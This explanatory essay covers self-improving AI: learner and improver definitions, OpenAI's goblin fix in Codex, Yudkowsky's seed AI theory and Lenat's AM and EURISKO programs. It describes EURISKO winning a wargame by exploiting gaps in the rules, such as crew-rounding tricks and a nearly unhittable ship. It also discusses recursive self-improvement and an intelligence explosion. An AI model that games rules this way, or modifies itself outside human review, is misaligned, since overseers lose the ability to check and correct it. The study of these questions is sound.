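# Designed architectures and learned systems for self-improving AI

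## What does it mean for an AI system to improve itself?

A self-improving AI system helps make itself better at its work. Recursive self-improvement is the stronger case, where a system's improvements also make it better at producing further improvements. Researchers have pursued both with two kinds of system. A designed architecture is an AI system whose programmers specify its parts and the connections between them, which in principle lets the system inspect and rewrite those parts. A learned system gets its abilities mainly from training a neural network on data or feedback, and the usual way to improve it is more or better training.

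Both traditions can be traced to an argument that the British statistician I. J. Good made in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

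### Programs, networks and scaffolds

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. To find overdue invoices, a programmer writes a rule that marks an invoice if the due date has passed and no payment has arrived. Anyone who knows the programming language can read the code, see why the program marked a given invoice, and change the rule. A cognitive architecture is a designed architecture that applies this approach to a whole mind. It is meant to supply every function a mind needs, such as memory, reasoning and the choice of actions, often as separate modules. Each module does a distinct job, and a programmer can change or remove it with limited effect on the rest.

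A neural network consists of many simple units in layers, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that records the connection's strength. Programmers choose the network's layout, but training sets the weights. During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that in a network that processes images, the first layers may come to detect edges and the deeper layers faces, even though nobody wrote rules for detecting either.

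A language model is a large neural network trained on text to produce text. Its first stage of training, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then trains the model further, for less time and on narrower material. Developers may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. After training, the model's weights traditionally stay fixed. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement "train-then-infer". A model is called frozen when its weights stay fixed while something around it changes.

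Changes outside the model are usually made to its scaffold, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code that connect the model to a task. Many papers call this a "harness". A language model on its own only turns text into more text. In a coding assistant, the scaffold passes the user's request to the model, runs the code that comes back, and returns any error messages so the model can try again. Such an assistant is a learned network inside a hand-written program, but it counts as a learned system because most of its ability comes from the network.

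### Learning, self-modification and recursion

When a language model rereads its draft and corrects an error, it improves that answer, but the next conversation starts from the same model as before. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls this local improvement and distinguishes it from changes that carry over into later work.

Learning does carry over, and it can do so without any change to the system's design. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, give the example of a robot that learns to grasp. The robot fails at some grasps, the training algorithm adjusts its network's weights in response, and it fails less often. The network's layout stays the same, and so does the rule that will make the next adjustment. This kind of learning can produce large improvements. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement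 in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, cite AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which surpassed the best human players after several hours of training against itself, without recursion.

Self-modification changes a system's design, meaning its code, the layout of its network or its set of parts. This doesn't necessarily make the system better. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, mentions computer viruses that rewrite their own code to escape detection but otherwise behave as before. Self-modification can also bring real gains that run out. For example, a program that speeds up other programs might work on its own source code and become faster, but no better at optimising. Yampolskiy's illustrative figures are a gain of 20% on the first pass and 3% on the second, then nothing after a few more.

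In learned systems, learning is hard to separate from self-modification. Turchin and Denkenberger note that definitions of self-improving AI typically exclude learning, but that for a neural network, learning is similar to changing the program. The weights determine much of the network's behavior, as lines of code do in a designed architecture.

Recursion requires a change in the process that produces changes. Suppose the grasping robot's software detects that its practice data contain too few slipping objects, revises its method of choosing practice attempts, and keeps the new method for later rounds. Han and colleagues express the difference in two equations, which in slightly simplified notation are:

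xₜ₊₁ = U(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

φₜ₊₁ = R(φₜ, xₜ, Dₜ)

The learner, x, is everything the robot acts with, such as its grasping policy and stored skills. D is the experience available in round t. The improver, φ, is the set of procedures that select experience, turn it into feedback, produce updates and decide which updates to accept. U is the operation that updates the learner, and R is the operation that revises the improver. In ordinary learning, the second equation leaves the improver unchanged, so φₜ₊₁ equals φₜ. The loop becomes recursive when the first equation uses a revised φ for the next update.

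In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), the improver can be a person, a fixed rule, a search process or a learned component. Whether a component belongs to the learner or the improver depends on how it is used, not what it is made of. For example, a neural network that predicts how objects move is part of the learner when it plans the next grasp, and part of the improver when it generates practice data.

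Whether recursive self-improvement already exists depends on the definition, and definitions vary. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) applies the term to any process in which an AI system helps to modify itself, keeps the modification, and uses the revised system in later work and later improvement. Language-model agents that edit their own code can meet that definition. Yampolskiy's stricter definition requires the system to get "better at getting better". By a similar standard, *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that no deployed system has convincingly qualified.

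Han and colleagues propose a test for the stricter claim. It gives one of two identical learners the old improver and the other the revised one, allows both the same resources, and compares their later gains on independent tests. A rising score is weaker evidence, because another round of data might have raised it under the old improver too.

### Five places to correct one mistake

An improvement also has a location. The locus of improvement is the place where someone or something makes the change, and there are five to distinguish:

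- stored rules, the explicit statements a system consults, such as an if-then rule in a designed architecture or a written instruction to a language model;
- the scaffold around the model;
- the weights;
- the training procedure, meaning the data, reward signals and algorithms that produce the weights;
- the research organisation, meaning the people, tools and AI systems that decide what to build and check whether it works.

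Written instructions are, strictly speaking, part of the scaffold, but they have their own entry because designed architectures stored so much of their knowledge as explicit rules.

A minor fault in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, shows how the five places differ. When Codex ran on the model GPT-5.5, it kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in its answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes corrections at three of the five places. The scaffold and weight corrections below are hypothetical.

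The quickest remedy was a stored rule. OpenAI added an instruction to the text that the model receives before the user's request, and according to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the ban also covers raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. A rule like this takes almost no effort to write and adds a little computation whenever the model reads it. It works only while it stays in that text, because it doesn't remove the model's inclination to mention goblins. OpenAI published a short command that removes the lines about goblins and launches Codex without them, for users who want the creatures back.

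A programmer (or Codex, editing its own code) could add a check to the scaffold that scans each answer for creature words and sends any answer containing them back for a rewrite. The check would persist across sessions and keep working if OpenAI swapped in a different model. It would require some programming and an extra run of the model for every rejected answer. It would also reject some answers that use the words legitimately. When OpenAI searched its training data for creature words, most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

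Fine-tuning would address the inclination itself. A developer could collect answers that mention goblins, rewrite them without goblins, and train the model a little further on the rewrites. The correction would then apply in every product that used the model, without an instruction or a filter, until a new model replaced the old one. There is some evidence that weight updates can make corrections that scaffold edits miss. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that changes both. On a task of cleaning up biological count data, its first weight update introduced a step that had not appeared in any scaffold edit, which rounded estimates to non-negative whole numbers. However, the knowledge gained this way was specific to each task and depended on an automatic scorer.

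Fine-tuning can take little data and money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites cases that used as few as 1,000 examples, and a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Side effects are harder to plan for. Training for an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT led OpenAI's models to mention goblins and other creatures more often. As creature words became more common under that personality, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

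That personality led OpenAI to examine the training procedure. Its staff used Codex to compare outputs with and without creature words, and found that the reward signal meant to encourage nerdiness favoured the creature versions in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. Some of the model's own outputs had then gone into later training data, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the data. Correcting the training procedure in this way affects every model it later produces, but doesn't change existing models. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so Codex needed the written instruction.

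Changes to training also take a long time to evaluate. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) explains that when developers add documents to an early stage of training, they can evaluate the effect only after the later stages, so they must rerun those stages at full scale each time they revise the documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the resources needed to train a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

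The last correction was to the research organisation. OpenAI saw the first clear signs of the problem in November 2025, when a check found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. It did not find the increase especially alarming, and months passed before it traced the cause. The investigation took staff time and caused delay, but it gave researchers new tools for auditing model behaviour, which they can also use on other faults and on models after GPT-5.5. OpenAI gives no before-and-after comparison, so it is unknown whether the tools make the next fault quicker to trace.

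Each correction also needs an acceptance test, a check used to decide whether to keep the change, such as a proof, a benchmark score or a human review. Small gains take a lot of testing to confirm. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a chess programmer's estimate that verifying a 1% improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games between the old and new versions.

Which part of a system changes does not determine whether the change is recursive. OpenAI's staff made changes deep in the training procedure, but people directed the work and Codex only assisted. A coding assistant that wrote itself the rule "try any new rule on ten old cases before keeping it" would have changed its own process of improvement, even though a written rule is the easiest part of the system to change.

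### What the two traditions assumed

The two traditions began with different assumptions about modularity, self-modification and locus.

Advocates of designed architectures held that intelligence needs distinct modules built by programmers. Self-improvement gave them a further reason to want modules, since a system can repair a fault more easily if its parts are identifiable. Advocates of learned systems expected training to supply most of the organisation. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, proposed simulating a child's mind and educating it, and hoped the child-brain would contain "so little mechanism" that programming it would be easy. Good similarly expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and thought the network would largely handle meaning itself if its builders chose the parameters correctly.

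Self-modification mattered most to people designing AI architectures. Eliezer Yudkowsky's term "seed AI" refers to an AI designed to understand and rewrite itself. According to Turchin and Denkenberger, such an AI would need a model of itself, access to its own source code and the ability to understand it, and a goal that it believes calls for self-improvement. A learned system can improve without any of these, because the training algorithm adjusts its weights from outside.

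The designers located self-improvement in the program's own rules and code, while the learning tradition located it in the weights, which change through training that people set up. Good's argument requires neither, because his machine designs other machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets his argument as a claim about feedback in technological development, which could run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure together. Yampolskiy also considered a hybrid of an AI program and a human scientist. He classed it as indirect recursive improvement, reserving "direct" for cases where the system itself makes every modification. He saw the AI research of his day as a limited version of the hybrid, but argued that while the human scientists remain unenhanced "we can't really talk about self-improvement". If the scientists don't have to be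 enhanced, a whole laboratory can be the thing that improves, and what matters is how much its AI systems contribute to the next round of improvement.

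## How was a seed AI made of designed modules meant to improve itself?

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described what a seed AI would have to contain and how it would improve itself. He was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit. The paper appeared in print in 2007. Most of it is a theory of general intelligence, because he thought a system had to be intelligent before it could usefully improve itself. He had not built such a system, and the paper contains no experiments.

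### The case for many specialised parts

Yudkowsky began by blaming the past failures of AI research on "physics envy", the search for one simple process that would explain all of intelligence. Physicists have explained a great many phenomena with a few equations. AI researchers, he argued, had spent most of fifty years looking for something similar, and had credited intelligence to logical deduction, then to parallel processing, then to randomness. When a project disappointed, researchers dropped its idea instead of combining it with others. His example was EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's program of self-modifying rules. Yudkowsky thought its results were significant, but later AI projects reused almost nothing from its design.

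Yudkowsky's alternative came from evolutionary psychology. Natural selection has no foresight, so it builds on what an organism already has by adding parts that are useful at the time. A new part can rely on an older one only if the older one is already common in the species. If five genes for parts of the eye each occurred independently in 20% of a population, only one individual in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Complex organs therefore accumulate in layers that the whole species shares, and selection doesn't tend to keep the layers simple or alike. Yudkowsky concluded that the brain, like the rest of the body, consists of many different parts that depend on each other. Each does an internal job that behavior depends on, just as catching prey depends on a working heart.

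This argument is about human intelligence, and Yudkowsky did not claim that an AI had to copy the human design. Programmers, unlike evolution, can plan several parts together. He expected a successful AI to start as a crude but complete set of parts and grow more complex from there, whereas our ancestors had very complex brains long before they had general intelligence. But he warned against leaving out a part because its purpose isn't obvious. For example, studies of people with brain damage suggest that the brain's face-recognition area, which seems to have nothing to offer an early AI, also helps people acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise.

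This argument does not establish that programmers must design the parts. Evolution, which Yudkowsky himself described as design-and-test with zero intelligence, produced a brain full of specialised parts, and a simple training procedure might do the same. He accepted that neural networks could learn a wide range of problems if small changes brought gradual gains and there was enough computing power. But he argued that "Genericity is not the same as generality," so he classed them as useful tools and not as complete minds.

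### Five levels, from code to deliberation

Yudkowsky named his theory "deliberative general intelligence". It divides a mind into five levels, each made out of the one below.

The lowest level is code, the programs and data structures that programmers write. It corresponds to neurons in a human. All the higher levels run on code, but code is fragile. Changing one instruction at random usually crashes an ordinary program, while a similar change to a neural network tends to make it slightly worse.

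Sensory modalities, such as vision, are built on top of the code. A modality processes raw input in layers, with simple features like edges feeding into more elaborate ones. Its main function is to track what stays the same when the input changes. If someone tilts a chess pawn, the light reaching the eye changes, but the viewer still sees the same pawn. In Yudkowsky's theory, a modality also runs in reverse, so the mind can construct an image from high-level features. An AI wouldn't need human senses. For its early stages, he suggested modalities for simulated billiard balls, a 100 × 100 Go board, or computer code.

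Programmers write the modalities, but the AI has to learn the next level, concepts, from the experience that modalities provide. Suppose an AI plays a game in which some objects open a lock, and it notices that the colours of the successful objects cluster together. It can store that cluster as the concept "red", then use it to recognise other red things or apply it to a mental image to picture a red lemon.

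Thoughts combine concepts into a structure that changes the current mental image. Yudkowsky asked his readers to picture a triangular light bulb. He saw a glass pyramid with smoothed edges, which he had put together on the spot from two concepts he already had. Each thought is made for a single occasion out of reusable concepts.

The top level is deliberation, in which the AI uses sequences of thoughts to explain, predict, plan, discover or design. An AI that can deliberate could try to design a better version of its own code.

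Yudkowsky thought the most damaging mistake in AI was to program a high level directly and leave out the levels beneath it. Older AI programs often represented a hamburger as a named token linked to other tokens, with no sensory experience behind any of them. He compared this to engineers who want a machine to add but don't know how addition works, so they type in every sum as a separate fact. A table of every sum of two 32-bit numbers would need 18 billion billion entries. A processor doesn't need the table because it applies a few rules to the individual bits. He conceded that the comparison was partly unfair and didn't prove that the same mistake caused AI's real difficulties.

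### What the levels make changeable

The levels also determine how much of itself an AI can modify. For example, a programmer could give it the concept "five" by writing a routine that counts objects and outputs a label. The routine would run fast, but the AI could use it only for the kinds of object the programmer had in mind, and couldn't take it apart. Yudkowsky called this problem opacity.

Alternatively, the AI could learn a procedure from simpler concepts. It would remember one group of five objects, pair each one with an object in the new group, and check that nothing is left over on either side. This is slower, but the AI can change the steps. If it requires a leftover object in the new group, it has a test for "more than five". If it drops the remembered example and pairs off two new groups, it has a test for "the same number". Yudkowsky's rule was "What the AI creates, the AI can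 use and improve." Lenat had met the same problem in EURISKO, where the hardest part was finding a way to write the rules so that changes would sometimes improve them instead of breaking them.

In Yudkowsky's theory, a mind has specialised subsystems, but each contributes to several mental talents, and each talent draws on several subsystems. Talents and acquired knowledge combine in the same many-to-many way to produce skills such as programming. He rejected the idea of one module per skill, such as a chess module and a language module, and thought that a collection of such separate programs could never add up to general intelligence. His example of such a program was IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which solved one problem by a method that was very different from the human one and didn't carry over to other problems.

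This weakens the hope that a modular AI could safely change one part at a time. Yudkowsky's parts have distinct jobs, but many of them can't be removed without stopping the whole system. He asked for code that was "as modular as possible given the highly interconnected nature of the cognitive supersystem". An AI built this way might find the part responsible for a fault quite easily but still have trouble predicting what else a repair would affect.

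### How the AI would work on itself

In the 2002 version, a seed AI would develop in partnership with its programmers. People would do nearly all the work at first, and the AI would contribute whatever intelligence it had. Later usage is narrower, and the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum, defines a seed AI as one that improves itself by rewriting its source code without human intervention.

At first, the AI could improve only small parts of itself, and the programmers would have to supply a clear measure of success, such as how quickly a memory search returns a result. Even a weak AI would have some advantages at this work, because it wouldn't get bored and could carry out long sequences of simple steps far faster than a person can.

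To go further, the AI would need to understand code better than people do. Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter who works one pixel at a time, because people evolved to see objects but have to reason their way through code. He proposed giving the AI a sensory modality for code, or "codic cortex", that would let it perceive what a piece of code does roughly as people perceive a chess pawn.

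Yudkowsky's test case was the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. One program can compute a term by calling itself for the two earlier terms, while another can loop from the start of the sequence, keeping the last two numbers. The programs look different, but a good code modality would present them as the same algorithm. An AI with this ability could tell whether a rewrite had changed a component's purpose or only its form. Yudkowsky expected such an AI to outdo people at programming before it matched their general intelligence. He also thought the modality would be very hard to build, partly because small changes to code have such large effects, and he gave no design for one.

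The AI would also need to know which of its parts were worth changing. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an imagined AI, Aisa, that observes its own heuristics, the rules of thumb it uses to solve problems. At first Aisa only detects when it is using a heuristic. It then notices patterns in when the heuristic comes up and what results it has, so it can predict both. Finally, it acts on what it has learned. If giving one process more computing power produces thoughts that help in a certain kind of situation, Aisa does so whenever that situation recurs.

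Yudkowsky described four levels of connection between a model and the thing it represents. A sensory connection means only that the model corresponds to the thing. A predictive one allows correct predictions, a decisive one lets the system choose well among a few known actions, and a manipulative one lets it invent actions to achieve a goal. He argued that Aisa needs a manipulative connection to itself before its statements about "Aisa" mean more than a label the programmers typed in. To say "I", it must also treat its own future behaviour as something it decides. For example, Aisa might predict that a similar AI will use a certain heuristic, but it can *plan* its own use of that heuristic.

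In this example, Aisa reallocates computing power but does not change its code. To rewrite its code, Aisa would need to use introspection and the code modality together to trace a weakness in its thinking to the program responsible.

An AI that improves one of its components becomes part of the cause of that component, which Yudkowsky called self-encapsulation. Suppose Aisa rewrites its memory search, and its programmers later make it better at reasoning about algorithms. Aisa can then improve the memory search again, which the programmers may not have had in mind. If Aisa has worked on only a few small components, these secondary gains will be small and may not lead to a third round. If it has rewritten much of itself, a single improvement in its reasoning could lead to improvements in many places.

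Subsystems produce talents, talents produce skills, and the AI completes the loop by using one of those skills, programming, to improve the subsystems. Adding to its expertise takes some intelligence, improving its talents takes more, and improving the subsystems that produce those talents takes the most.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

Yudkowsky distinguished this loop from processes that speed up without any change in what drives them. He divided a self-improving process into an improver and a content base, which is the material the improver works on. In a weakly self-improving process, the improver stays roughly constant and the feedback takes place within the content base. In human culture, for example, knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, but the brains that acquire it have hardly changed in the past fifty thousand years. Human evolution is another example, with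 natural selection as the improver and genes as the content.

In a strongly self-improving process, changes to the content base directly make the improver more intelligent. Yudkowsky knew of no example in nature and proposed seed AI as the first. In Han and colleagues' notation, a weak process changes the learner x but leaves the improver φ nearly the same, while in a strong process gains in x also improve φ.

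Yudkowsky didn't think the rapid growth of human culture, which happened while brains stayed the same, showed that a seed AI would grow at least as quickly. Culture had a powerful improver, the human brain, from the beginning, while a seed AI would start with a very weak one. Its early progress could be slower than exponential, and its later progress could be faster. Its progress would depend on whether each improvement revealed enough new improvements to reach the next one. He compared this to a row of dominoes, where the spacing determines whether one falls or all of them do.

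### The epochs as a measuring scale

Yudkowsky described several scales for the development of a seed AI. The one for human-driven and AI-driven improvement has four numbered epochs. The first refers to an optimising compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions and makes it run faster without changing what it does. He stopped at four because he regarded AI at or above human level as a taboo subject in the field, but he named the two obvious successors in the text.

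| Epoch | What the AI contributes | What drives progress |
|---|---|---|
| First | Optimisations of the kind a compiler makes, with no improvements to the design | The programmers, who do no better than they would with an ordinary compiler |
| Second | Improvements to a handful of components, too few to speed up the work noticeably | The programmers, whose major improvements very occasionally lead to a further one by the AI |
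| Third | A significant amount of improvement, and perhaps a significant share of the programmers' former work | Almost entirely the programmers' creativity ("strongly" programmer-dominated) |
| Fourth | Improvements of roughly the same kind as the programmers make | Both, but the programmers are better at it or have more working time ("weakly" programmer-dominated) |
| Unnumbered | About as much improvement as the programmers | Both equally |
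| Unnumbered | More improvement than the programmers | Mainly the AI |

The scale has no numerical thresholds, and an AI's place on it depends on more than how much of the work the AI does. An AI could write most of the code and remain in the third epoch if people still had nearly all the ideas that led to progress. Yudkowsky had a single program and its programmers in mind, but the same distinctions apply to a laboratory and its AI systems.

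A separate scale measures whether the AI's improvements lead to more improvements. At the first stage, the AI applies a fixed set of routines until they produce no further improvements, like Yampolskiy's self-optimising program. At the second, it can search for improvements, but it needs exponentially more computing power to keep making steady gains, and it finds only certain kinds. At the third, it nearly always has some possible improvements in view, but it sees new kinds only as a result of its programmers' work. At the fourth, its own changes sometimes make it creative or perceptive enough to see possibilities it couldn't see before. An AI can therefore move a long way up the first scale, by taking over routine work, without moving far up the second.

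A third scale describes how well the AI understands its own code, from rearranging instructions to explaining how an algorithm contributes to intelligence as a whole. At the higher stages, the AI can invent new algorithms for itself, but Yudkowsky pointed out that these aren't necessarily better than the ones it already has.

### What the plan took for granted

The plan is circular, since it relies on an AI's intelligence to help build an intelligent AI. Yudkowsky answered that people have to do the first part. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI", and that a system without significant intelligence would never leave the first epoch. He allowed that self-improvement might in theory start from an unintelligent core, since evolution had produced intelligence without being intelligent. That possibility worried him because he couldn't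 think of a way to give such a system human moral concerns.

He also acknowledged that the theory was descriptive, not instructions for building anything. It lists the jobs each level must do, but often not how to do them. For example, a concept must be able to recognise things, alter mental images, combine with other concepts, and be learnable from experience with a practical amount of computing. Yudkowsky thought each requirement was hard to meet alone, and called meeting them all together the fundamental challenge of building a system that learns this way. Without a solution, the upper levels cannot work and self-improvement cannot begin.

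Yudkowsky thought that if people solved these problems, the rest would probably follow. By then human programmers would have built an AI and improved it to roughly human level, and he argued that it would be strange if an AI at that level could never learn to do the same job. He also saw no reason for progress to stop there. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while the computer chips of 2002 performed billions of steps a second. An AI can also move to larger hardware. Our ancestors' prefrontal capacity grew about sixfold relative to other primates over five million years. Computing power grows that much in 3.9 years if it doubles every 18 months. These comparisons suggest that an AI could exceed human intelligence, but they don't show how hard that would be. Yudkowsky said he had no idea where open-ended self-improvement would begin or how fast it would go.

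### What Yudkowsky had revised by 2006

Yudkowsky (2006) withdrew some of this in *Re*, a mailing-list reply to Eric Baum, who wrote *What is Thought?*. He no longer called intelligence complex unless he could say specifically how. He now thought that saying "complexity" produces intelligence explains no more than saying magic does. He still considered the 2002 theory a decent hypothesis about how *human* intelligence evolved. But the revision somewhat weakens his attack on physics envy. If nobody knows how intelligence works, the failure of simple theories up to 2002 is weak evidence that no simple theory can succeed.

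He also made smaller changes. He now described the growth of culture as "accelerating" instead of "exponential", and doubted that human evolution had accelerated at all before it crossed some threshold. He had previously stated that a seed AI is a strongly self-improving process, but now said he thought it should be possible to construct some minds that are. He kept the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement.

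Baum questioned that distinction. He suggested that the top level of an intelligent system might have to be simple and fixed, like an auctioneer who knows nothing about the goods and only picks the highest bid, and that a system could become very intelligent by improving only the levels below. Yudkowsky replied that this made little difference to recursive self-improvement, because an AI can use its entire intelligence to improve itself, whichever level does the improving. That reply seems right but incomplete. Baum's auctioneer is in effect an acceptance test, so if it never changes, every improvement depends on how accurate that test is.

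Baum's other objection was that culture also improves the improver. People invented the axiomatic method, which made them better at thinking, and passed it on through language. Yudkowsky agreed that much of human mental software might be cultural, but held that it only operates a machine that people never built and can't alter. People can't, for example, think their neurons into running at 200 MHz instead of 200 Hz. "The further down you reach, the more power", he wrote. This makes the distinction more a matter of degree than it was in 2002, because culture changes part of the improver and a seed AI would be able to change far more of it.

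They also disagreed about whether improvements would run out. Baum considered creating intelligent software an NP-hard problem, one of a class for which no known method stays practical as the problem grows. Yudkowsky accepted that this was true of *optimal* intelligence. But he argued that if every improvement were that hard to find, each step in human evolution should have taken exponentially more generations than the last, which did not happen. If evolution had been searching where large gains were still easy to find, an AI would eventually reach the hard problems too, but he expected it to be far more intelligent than any human by then. The evolutionary record indicates only that improvements were within reach of the apes that became human, not how many remain within reach of a system that starts from human level.

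## What happened when a program could rewrite its own rules?

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began work on EURISKO more than twenty years before Yudkowsky described seed AI. EURISKO, which Yudkowsky later praised, was a program whose rules could modify themselves. It grew out of an earlier program, AM, which could invent mathematical concepts but couldn't change its own methods.

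### How AM ran out of ideas

AM, short for Automated Mathematician, explored elementary mathematics without a fixed goal. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1982) says he gave it 243 heuristics and 115 concepts from set theory, the mathematics of collections. Some heuristics proposed new concepts, some filled in facts about existing ones, and some rated how interesting a concept was. AM kept a list of possible tasks, such as finding examples of equal sets, with reasons for doing each one. It took the task with the best reasons, looked up the relevant heuristics and applied them.

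*Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes how AM got from sets to numbers in a few such steps. AM compared random sets and found that very few were equal, so a heuristic led it to try a looser equality test. The original test removed matching elements from two sets until both were empty. The looser test didn't require the elements to match, so it only checked whether the sets were the same size. Another heuristic then produced a standard object for each size, and Lenat named these objects numbers.

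AM went on from numbers to addition, multiplication and divisors. A heuristic that looked for extreme cases picked out the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes. AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. It based its conjectures only on patterns in the examples it had tried, and proved none of them.

In its longest run, which took an hour of computing time, AM defined about 200 new concepts, and Lenat judged about half of them reasonable. Then it began to produce junk, such as numbers that are both odd and even. The journalist George Johnson, who interviewed Lenat about the decline, reported in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984) that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat attributed this to AM using heuristics written for sets after it had reached number theory.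 Adding some new heuristics by hand raised the share slightly, so he decided to build a program that could find its own.

### A rule made of slots

AM's heuristics were lumps of code that the program couldn't inspect. EURISKO stored each heuristic as a unit, a record divided into named slots, in the same format that it used for mathematical concepts. One of these units held the heuristic that had led AM from equal sets to sets of the same size. In plainer words than Lenat used, some of its slots were:

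| Slot | Contents |
|---|---|
| When to apply it | A test comes out true less than 5% as often as the average test |
| Resources needed | At least 10 seconds of computing time and 300 memory cells |
| Task to add | Look for more general versions of the test |
| Ratings to change | Lower the test's Worth by 10% and that of its narrower versions by 50%; raise that of its broader versions by 20% |
| Good example | Turning "equal sets" into "same length" |
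| Bad example | Turning "equal sets" into "same first element" |
| Worth | 600 |

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes how Worth, a score from 0 to 1,000 for how useful a unit had been, affected what the program did next. EURISKO chose a topic, then the highest-rated task on that topic's list, then the heuristics relevant to the task. Other things being equal, it preferred heuristics that had a higher Worth, ran faster or were more specific. It recorded what each heuristic produced and how long it took, and other heuristics used these records to adjust the scores. EURISKO could delete or archive a heuristic whose Worth fell too low, so Worth also served as an acceptance test for new rules.

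Because heuristics and mathematical concepts had the same format, a heuristic that modified one could modify the other. It could even modify itself.

### One rule, rewritten

Lenat traced this process for H13, a heuristic for creating more specialised versions of anything that was only occasionally useful. H13 was itself only occasionally useful, so EURISKO applied it to itself and produced 298 variants. Two were potentially better than the original, 180 did the same thing in fewer situations, 107 would practically never run, four were equivalent to the original, and five were harmful.

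EURISKO also tried to make H13 more general. One of H13's slots contained a condition with two parts: the current task was to specialise something, *and* no slot had yet been chosen for the change. EURISKO replaced the "and" with an operator that ignored the second part. The new version ran even when a slot had already been chosen, and it flooded the program with tasks and then with worthless concepts. Another heuristic detected the flood, deleted the new version, and wrote several rules that would have prevented the replacement. One of these rules, which earned a high Worth, forbade replacing "and" in the conditions of a heuristic.

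Lenat then ran EURISKO again from the start, keeping only the four new heuristics with the highest Worth, including that one. H13 now produced 39 variants of itself instead of 298. EURISKO worked through 75 tasks instead of 500 and took 9 minutes of computing time instead of 34. It still found two potentially useful variants.

This comes close to the test that Han and colleagues proposed for recursive self-improvement, because the same program ran the same task with its old rules and with its revised ones. With the revised rules, the search took much less work but didn't find more. But the four heuristics came from the first run of that task, so their success on the second run is weak evidence of how they would do elsewhere. They also left four harmful variants, and Lenat found that only rules written by hand could keep those out.

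EURISKO had less success improving its main control loop. Lenat had stored the loop as units too, so that the program could improve how it chose topics, tasks and rules, but its attempts always caused bugs.

### Two tournament wins

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame in which players design fleets of spaceships on a trillion-credit budget. Each ship has about 50 parameters, and the rules fill more than 100 pages. Fleet design usually decides the battle, so the game suited a program that was good at searching through designs. Lenat, who had never played it, typed in 146 units describing the game and a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. Most human players brought similar fleets to the tournament.

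EURISKO altered the fleet and simulated a battle between the old and new versions, which took between 2 and 30 minutes. It compared the winner with the loser and proposed design rules that would explain the result. If several rules fitted the earlier battles, it designed new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. The alterations were random at first, but the surviving rules increasingly guided them.

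The result was a fleet of 96 ships, most of them small, slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. In a typical battle at the 1981 national tournament, EURISKO lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost about five. EURISKO then had 81 ships and its opponent 15, and after four more exchanges the opponent had none. Several opponents resigned within a round or two, and EURISKO's fleet won the tournament.

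Many of EURISKO's advantages came from gaps in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so they still had enough crew after the first hit. After a lifeboat survived round after round in a simulation, EURISKO also added a tiny ship to its fleet that almost nothing could hit. In the final, Lenat pointed out to his opponent that this ship could hold the front line alone while the others were repaired, as many times as necessary, and the opponent surrendered. Lenat acknowledged that little of this would apply to real naval design.

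The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final version only a week or so before the event. Many of EURISKO's best designs were now illegal or useless, but most of the general heuristics it had learned from the game still worked. One of them recommended choices that were nearly extreme. EURISKO used it to design a ship with practically no defence, and won again. According to Lenat, the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stayed away. The second win is better evidence of self-improvement than the first, because heuristics learned on one problem helped with another.

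Lenat estimated that he deserved 60% of the credit for these wins and EURISKO 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. EURISKO ran overnight, and each morning he deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He credited the program with all the innovative designs and with recognising the value of most of them. He recognised the value of the rest and caught errors that would otherwise have wasted a lot of time. He gave no results for EURISKO without the morning review. Because that review was part of the acceptance test, the wins don't show how well EURISKO could judge its own rules.

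### Results in other domains

Lenat applied EURISKO to eight domains. By his account, it found both valuable concepts and useful heuristics in only two, fleet design and three-dimensional computer chips.

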